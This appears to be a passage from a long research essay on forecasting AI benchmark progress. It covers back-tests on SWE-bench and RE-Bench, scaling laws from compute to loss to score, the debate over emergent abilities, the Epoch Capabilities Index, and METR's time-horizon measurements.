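The forecasts erred in both directions. All three were closer than assuming no change, which would have missed by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. On Cybench the curve predicted about two-thirds of the gain. On RE-Bench it predicted less than a quarter, so it was only slightly better than assuming no change.

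Some of these errors come from differences in how people ran the tests. The RE-Bench forecast relied on results that METR got with little elicitation effort, but the final score is the best that anyone reported. That score, from Gemini 3 Pro, covers only five of the seven tasks. The starting score of 0.61 came from another setup, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 128 half-hour attempts, according to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025). The true error on RE-Bench could therefore be considerably smaller or larger than 0.40.

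The Cybench result is for the *unguided* version, which gives the model no hints about intermediate steps. The researchers had noticed that their two Cybench forecasts, 55% and 66%, were close together, and suggested that few people had yet tried hard to raise scores on the test. If so, some of the later rise may have come from better elicitation, which the earlier data could not show.

The size of the error on SWE-bench Verified depends on which source reports the score. *AI in 2025* (2025) gives 74% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro near the end of the year, which makes the forecast 13 points too high instead of 6.

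The researchers' central estimate for a 90% score on SWE-bench Verified was March 2026. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model had scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The publication date was about a month after the central estimate and well inside the forecast's 95% interval, which is close for a prediction made fourteen months ahead.

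However, scores reached 90% in a sudden jump rather than along the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, scored 80.8%, so the top score had not risen since the end of 2025. It then rose 13 points in two months. The curve was too high in January and February and too low in April, and it happened to cross 90% close to the date of the jump. If Anthropic had published the higher score six months later, the same curve would have looked much worse.

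The flat stretch could also have misled anyone estimating the ceiling from the scores. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had assumed that the test saturates well below 100% and had not been sure that 93.9% was possible. A forecaster who put the ceiling at 85% in February would have ruled out any model ever reaching 90%. The original forecast's ceiling of 100% caused a smaller error.

The date also depends on what counts as reaching the threshold. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and it had used an early version internally since February 24, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card. The low-elicitation forecast for 90% was January 2028, almost two years after the high-elicitation forecast, so the assumption about scaffolds changed the forecast date by far more than the final error of one month.

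RE-Bench scores were forecast to reach the expert level of 1 around December 2026, and they reached it about a year early. That date was also inside the 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval almost eight years wide is likely to contain the result, but it is of little use for planning.

### Models stronger than any in the data

Forecasts of the frontier always concern models better than those in the data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much difference this makes in a related problem, estimating a model's full benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. Researchers do this because running a large model on a full benchmark is expensive. The methods use older models, whose answers to every question are available, to learn how answers on a small sample relate to the full score.

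The researchers tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a model's full score from its answers to 50 questions. In the first experiment, the researchers used a random 75% of the models to predict the scores of the other 25%. In the second, they used the weakest half to predict the scores of the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error of five methods in percentage points.

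| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of the 50 answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on the 50 answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| P-IRT | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Among similar models, regression's error was more than a third lower than that of a plain average, but on stronger models it was about three times the average's. More data about the new model barely helped the regression. With 200 questions, its error was still 11.1 points, while the average's had fallen to 2.0. The regression relied on a pattern in which questions went with a high total among weak models, and that pattern did not hold for strong ones.

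Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) did better because it starts from the plain average. It predicts the model's result on every question, then adjusts the average according to whether the 50 sampled questions look easier or harder than the rest. If the predictions are useless, the adjustment tends toward zero, leaving roughly the plain average. But AIPW's advantage over the plain average shrank from 30% among similar models to 13% on stronger ones.

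*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern on seven data sets. It trained the methods on the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the top 30%. AIPW performed best, and the other structured methods did worse than the average of a random sample.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ruan and colleagues, who also extrapolated from weak models to strong ones and did well. One likely reason is that Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-curve with only a few parameters to a handful of complete benchmark scores, whereas the regression had to learn a separate weight for each of 50 answers. P-IRT, which also assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability along an S-curve, had an error of only 5.1 points on stronger models. Assuming a sensible curve shape seems to reduce the error, though P-IRT still did worse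 than the plain average.

The problem is easier than forecasting in one important respect, because the new model already exists and has answered some of the questions. Someone predicting next year's frontier score has no answers from the future model.

### Whether the link between compute and scores stays fixed

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent back-tests in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download, to estimate what score developers can attain with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should fall below. They fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025.

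On four of the six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result for deciding how much compute to buy, but it is less reassuring for forecasting the frontier. A two-point shortfall means that 4% of new models score above the curve instead of 2%, and those are likely to include the record-setters.

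The researchers also tested the curve only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, to avoid extrapolation. They were checking whether the relationship between compute and scores stayed the same, not whether the curve held for larger models. Most test periods were only three months long.

On the hardest level of MATH, the relationship did change, and newer models beat the curve more often than a stable relationship would predict. The researchers fitted a second model, based on size and release date, to a longer stretch of data that included releases up to March 2026. In this fit, the estimated attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. An estimate based on the early relationship of how large a model must be to solve these problems would therefore have been far too high.

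MMLU-Pro looked stable from one period to the next, but the estimate for a model of the same size rose from 15% to 52% over a longer span. A back-test that covers only one quarter will miss this kind of change, because small quarterly shifts can add up to a large one over several years.

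## Scaling experiments and abilities that appear suddenly

Many of the models in these back-tests came from different developers, who used different data and training methods. A developer can run a more controlled test by training a series of increasingly large models with the same recipe and using the smaller ones to predict the next one's scores. Like Owen's back-test, these scaling experiments predict scores for a known amount of compute, not for a given date.

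Developers usually predict a model's benchmark score in two steps. They first predict its pretraining loss from compute, or from model size and the amount of training text, and then predict the score from the loss.

### From compute to loss

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its loss on one token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If q is 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if q rises to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over a large body of text, and developers often describe it with the formula

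L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains because nobody can predict text perfectly.

The loss tends to fall smoothly because it averages over a huge number of tokens and reflects every small improvement. If q rises from 1% to 2%, the loss falls, even though the model would still almost always guess wrong. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in particular skills. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models learn individual skills abruptly, and that many such changes add up to a smooth loss curve.

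Even the loss follows the formula only if the developer trains the small models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They varied the *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a usable curve. With 64, the trend was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

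Longer extrapolations were unreliable even with good settings. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but moved apart at larger sizes, because the estimates of E varied widely. The ceiling of an S-curve causes the same difficulty. In a comparison of two model designs, one eventually overtook the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one.

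### From loss to score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested both steps on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion. The 16 small models together used less than 1% of the compute of the two large ones. The 7-billion and 13-billion models took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16 small runs, so this was a long extrapolation.

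For the first step, the researchers used the formula above to predict a model's *task loss* from N and D. Task loss measures how little probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer. For the second step, they fitted an S-curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 snapshots of the small models taken during training. The final predictions were within 2 points on four benchmarks, including MMLU, and off by about 4 points on average across all eight.

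The first step was not always the more accurate one. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the predicted task loss was off by 13% for one large model and 16% for the other. Task loss is averaged over short answers, which contain far less text than the samples used to measure pretraining loss, so it is noisier. Some of this error could be anticipated from the small models, because benchmarks on which a small model's task loss fluctuated most at the end of training tended to have the largest prediction errors, with a correlation of 0.82.

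Question format also mattered. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities models assigned to the full text of each option, which gives a useful signal even for small models. They found that models cannot reliably choose among the letters A, B, C and D until they have several billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues used letters for MMLU, which may partly explain why the smaller GPT-3 models scored no better than chance. A developer can avoid these chance-level scores by changing the format, but the forecast then applies to a different version of the test than the published scores do.

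The second step also depends on the training data. According to Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper, models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities only if they learned from the same data. Frontier developers keep changing their data. They also train their models further after pretraining, which Zhang and colleagues note can change scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same.

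### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a well-known success of this approach. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve was L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code, and the prediction was highly accurate.

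OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. For each programming problem, the *pass rate* is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI assumed that

−mean[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

with positive constants α and k. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

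This is strong evidence, because OpenAI made the predictions in advance and across a thousandfold gap in compute. But the predictions covered something narrower than the HumanEval score. The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. That excluded problems the small models never solved, where a sudden gain would be hardest to foresee.

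The average of the logarithms also does not determine the score. Two problems with pass rates of 50% have the same average logarithm as one at 25% and one at 100%, but the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 62.5% in the second.

The same report describes results on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a decision by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Among earlier models, the larger ones were less accurate, but GPT-4 reversed this trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

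### Tasks with no early trend

On other tasks, scores stay at chance until models reach a certain size. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts 137 abilities on the list by Wei, Tay and colleagues.

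For example, on a set of arithmetic problems such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. The same pattern appears on MMLU, where smaller models in the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families did no better than guessing.

Flat benchmark scores can easily mislead, as they did on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance, so greater scale was enough to improve the result.

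The size at which an ability appears also varies with the training recipe. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters and a GPT-3 model with 175 billion scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion scored above it. They suggest better data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A forecaster who estimated the required size from one model family could therefore be wrong about the next.

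Some of the suddenness comes from having so few models to compare. GPT-3's largest version used about 13 times as much compute as the next largest. With no model in between, even a gradual rise would look like a jump.

### The objection about scoring

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that a model's underlying accuracy improves smoothly and that all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden. If a task has L independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, the probability of getting them all right is p^L. The table shows this probability for ten steps.

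| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

From 50% to 70% per step, the overall score barely changes. From 80% to 95%, it rises by almost 50 points.

The researchers tested this explanation on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by how many digits or other characters were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also tried keeping the all-or-nothing scoring and adding many more test problems. Even the smallest models then scored above chance, which a small test had too few problems to detect.

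"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only when an answer matches the target exactly, and the other only when the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those rules overall. In a more direct test, the researchers rescored LaMDA's outputs with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

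Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores were still near chance. But they thought a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model gives a single answer. Schaeffer and colleagues explain those cases by noting that a multiple-choice score changes abruptly when the correct option becomes more probable than the others.

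Scoring probably does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites evidence of emergence under continuous measures too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports an experiment on *attention heads*, the components of a language model that determine which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. Altering a small set of these heads gave models abilities earlier than training would have. This suggests that some abilities depend on a few internal parts, which a model may learn suddenly.

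### Dating the visible jump

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a particular task, a smooth underlying measure gives the forecaster an earlier warning. On a test of 100 ten-step problems, a model with 50% accuracy per step would get no answers right about nine times out of ten. At 70%, it would get about three right on average. A forecaster who tracked only the full answers would see almost nothing of this 20-point gain in accuracy per step.

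Forecasters still have to turn that gain into a date. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves every year, the model will complete 90% of ten-step tasks after about 4.3 years. If the error rate halves every eighteen months, reaching that level will take about 6.4 years. Forecasters now have a trend to extend, but they are still as uncertain as usual about its pace.

Small errors in predicting the smooth measure also become large errors in predicting the score. A prediction of 95% per step implies that the model will complete 60% of the tasks, but it will complete 48% if the true figure is 93%, and 74% if it is 97%.

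The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Suppose a model's accuracy per step is 99% on half the problems and 61% on the other half, for an average of 80%. It will solve 46% of the problems, not the 11% in the table. A forecaster therefore needs to know how accuracy varies between problems, as well as the average. On real tasks, such as writing software, the number of steps may also be unclear, and a model may correct its own mistakes.

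Schaeffer and colleagues showed that performance was smooth across existing models, but they did not use the smaller models to predict the size at which the larger ones would succeed. Wei and colleagues likewise wrote that they could not predict the scale of a jump from their loss measurements. OpenAI came closer to a real test with HumanEval, where it measured low pass rates using many attempts and then extrapolated them, but its prediction covered only problems the small models could sometimes solve.

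A jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter in practice. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit, and a program with one serious bug may not run. For such tasks, the relevant date is when the whole answer becomes reliable, even if the model's accuracy on each part has been rising for years.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice question needs only one answer, so there are no step probabilities to multiply. But its score depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as how much it gives the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which the correct option gets a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each,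 but incorrectly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. Even a perfect forecast of the 0.4 would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

The researchers measured the effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's performance. When they measured performance by the log probability of the correct answer, about 90% of questions on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, had a correlation above 0.75. The share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options added up to 1. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

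The Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, but it is still hard to predict from compute because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A measure can therefore make a curve look smoother without making the score easy to predict.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out when a benchmark averages over many questions. A shift in probability from one wrong option to another may have no effect or may change the answer, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the correct one. They suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but had not shown that this would work. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

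Bhagia and colleagues' original method ignored the wrong answer options, and it predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU score with a relative error of 0.7%. When they tried a simpler way to include the wrong answers, by adding them to the task loss, the error rose to 20.2%. Individual questions may be hard to predict even when the total score follows a regular curve, at least among models with the same design and data.

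### How often score trends hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, estimated how common such regular curves are. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy. This fits Owen's finding that forecasts for single tasks are sometimes far off.

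The 39% may understate the share of tasks that can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues counted sudden jumps as failures, but some of these follow an S-curve, which a forecaster might be able to fit once the rise has begun. The design of an experiment can also make a task look irregular. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The trend was clearer in a study with a wider range.

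Still, forecasters have a problem if the pattern depends on such details. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell as the loss improved in one study but followed a clean curve in another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure the loss from web pages to code could also reverse which of two training data sets appeared to give better scores at the same loss.

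Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dispute the view that benchmark scores are unreliable to predict. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that random guessing would score zero. Under this formula, if a tenfold increase in compute raises Q from 30% to 50%, the next two tenfold increases raise it to 67% and then 80%.

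They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. The error averaged about 2 points and ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Two-step methods had errors about three times as large as the direct formula's, which the researchers attribute to first-step errors carrying over into the second step. Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with errors of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data.

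The two studies used different formulas and extrapolated over very different distances. Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with at most 6.7 times as much compute as those used in the fit, while the earlier study extrapolated by a factor of 80 to 200. If compute doubles every nine months, a 6.7-fold increase takes about two years. Their result is therefore encouraging for a developer planning its next model, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts several generations ahead.

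Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites newer work in which a formula with only two parameters fits accuracy directly, once scores are above chance. Lourie and colleagues (2026) still treat score predictions as unreliable. They recommend that researchers choosing between two designs compare pretraining losses instead, with the training data held fixed.

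Krajewski and colleagues accept similar limits. They fitted their curve only to models at least 5 points above chance, and found that predictions became unreliable below an amount of compute that varied by task. They also trained a second series of models on C4, a collection of web text. These models still improved predictably on general questions but stayed at chance on programming and math. The first series had learned both, from training data that included them. A forecaster who had seen only the C4 models would have had no trend to extrapolate on those tests, and couldn't have told from the scores that different training data would produce one.

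## Capability indices and time horizons

Any single test covers only part of AI's progress, often just a few years, because models score at chance at first and later saturate the test. Two scales are designed to cover more. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, and METR's time horizon is based on models' performance on tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to more than a day.

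### Putting different tests on one scale

The index uses a method that Ho and colleagues developed at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is an S-curve in the difference:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores rise steeply with capability if the questions are all about equally hard, and more gradually if they range from easy to very hard.

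Suppose model X has taken only an easy test, model Z only a hard one, and model Y both. For simplicity, assume both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

X scores 50% on the easy test, so both are at 0. Y's 88% on the same test has log-odds of 2, so Y is at 2. Y's 27% on the hard test has log-odds of −1, so that test is one unit above Y, at 3. Z's 73% on the hard test has log-odds of 1, so Z is at 4. X and Z have no test in common, but the formula implies that X would score about 5% on the hard test and Z about 98% on the easy one. On the easy test alone, the gain would be 38 percentage points from X to Y and 10 from Y to Z, although each step is two units of capability.

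The link between X and Z depends entirely on Y. If Y had scored 20% on the hard test, Z would move up by 0.4. The hard test's slope matters even more. If it were 2, the same four scores would put the test at 2.5 and Z at 3, halving the distance between Y and Z. Testing X on the hard test would help determine the slope, since X should score about 5% if the slope is 1 and under 1% if it is 2.

The data therefore need a lot of overlap in the benchmarks that different models were tested on. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They used least squares to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. To set the scale's zero point and unit, they gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty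 of 0 and a slope of 1.

Capability rose steadily, although nothing in the method forces it to, since the fit uses neither dates nor training compute. The frontier gained about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a gain of 0.55 is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is about 13 points on the scale Epoch AI uses to publish the index, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

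### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend that month would have expected later scores to take almost twice as long to reach as they did.

The published scores show the change. The frontier gained only 1.5 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then almost 27 in the nineteen months to Gemini 3 Pro. Starting the comparison at GPT-4 exaggerates the difference, because it leaves out the seven-point jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 just before. The early scores are also the least precise. GPT-4's score of 125.8 has an interval of 114.6 to 132.7, while Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.0 has an interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

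Epoch AI links the acceleration to *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. The first of these, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and compared their predictions for the following months. The best overall was a pair of separate lines, in which reasoning models start higher than other models and improve two to three times as fast. This could explain the five-month gap, because a single bent line fitted to data with an upward jump tends to bend before the jump.

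The same analysis found an acceleration in METR's time horizon and in an index of math tests, but not in scores on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal an acceleration. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and math, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so a forecaster should hesitate to apply the faster pace to a test of, say, legal judgment. Even for these three measures, Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, because several other accelerating curves also predicted well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's own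 version of the index for a further acceleration.

The size of any acceleration also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, less than half the 90% on the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI has equal-sized units the way the Celsius scale does, so a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" or "twice as fast" may describe the measure more than the AI. This is a serious objection to broad claims about the speed of progress, but it matters less for predicting test scores, because a forecaster can use an index with unequal units as long as it keeps growing steadily and its relationship to the scores stays the same.

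### From human working time to a horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. Each task typically gets about four attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

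METR then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, so its base-2 logarithm is α/β.

Suppose a model completes half of all one-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are then 4 to 1 (80%) on 15-minute tasks and 1 to 4 (20%) on four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the number of doublings per year.

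METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a one-hour horizon also does not necessarily have a 50% chance of success on every one-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

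The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks because METR fits only two numbers per model, which determine the whole curve. If the model in the example improved only on four-hour tasks, the fitted curve would flatten, and the model's 80% horizon could fall even though it had not got worse at anything. METR (2026) acknowledged this problem in a January note on the method's limits and said a more flexible curve would be better.

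### How new tasks changed the doubling time

In January 2026, METR released an expanded suite of 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which compares the two suites.

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
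| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | Not given |
| Expanded | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Expanded | Since 2024 | 89 days | Not given |

These differences in doubling time have a large effect on forecast dates. On the expanded suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, about five doublings short of a one-month task (167 working hours). Five doublings take 2.7 years at 196 days each, 1.8 years at 131 and 1.2 years at 89.

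Estimates of the doubling time vary partly because they cover different periods. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Forecasters who believe the pace has changed will prefer a recent period, but the fit then depends on fewer models.

The doubling times of 165 and 131 days both cover the period since 2023, so the difference comes from changes to the task suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new suite, estimated time horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320. These two models came out 986 days apart. Their time horizons are 5.7 doublings apart on the original suite, or 172 days per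 doubling, and 6.5 doublings apart on the expanded suite, or 151 days per doubling.

Some of the shift has more ordinary causes. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models and moved to different testing software, though it found that the software explained only a small share of the change. It concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The new doubling time falls within the old interval, but that is not very reassuring, because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks and most of the old tasks had stayed in the suite.

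In November 2026 METR changed the tasks again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgment. After what happened in January, a difference between the doubling times on the old and new suites would be weak evidence that AI progress itself had changed pace. Newsroom America also gives the doubling time on the original plot as four months, but METR's first published figure was about seven months, and four months fits only the later estimates for recent models.

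### Too few hard tasks

METR needed longer tasks because the best models were completing almost everything in the suite. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails as well as some that it usually completes.

Time horizon estimates are less precise when a suite has few long tasks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that take people eight hours or more. The original suite had 14 of these, so the standard error of the success rate is about 13 percentage points. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example, one doubling changes the success rate by about 17 points near the middle of the curve. Two standard errors are therefore about one and a half doublings, so the horizon could be almost three times too high or too low. The expanded suite had 31 such tasks, which reduces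 the factor to about two. METR's published intervals narrowed similarly, with the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

Running the same tasks more often would not help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

Newer models soon approached the limit of what the larger suite could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting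 in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' changed less. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Critics had already raised the problem in 2025. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* pointed to the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, from under two hours to more than twenty, and concluded that there was too little data. Another replied that the exponential trend appears with many different curves relating task length to success. Both can be right. A twofold error in one model's horizon is one doubling, or about four months at the 131-day pace, and a trend that covers years of progress can hold despite several such errors. However, the latest point is much less useful for describing what the newest model can do.

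### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t in METR's equation with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of joined segments, and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises. All the models shared one spline, so its shape shows how human time translates into difficulty for AI in general.

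The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task in the suite was barely harder for an AI model than a typical 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises and look identical on METR's chart.

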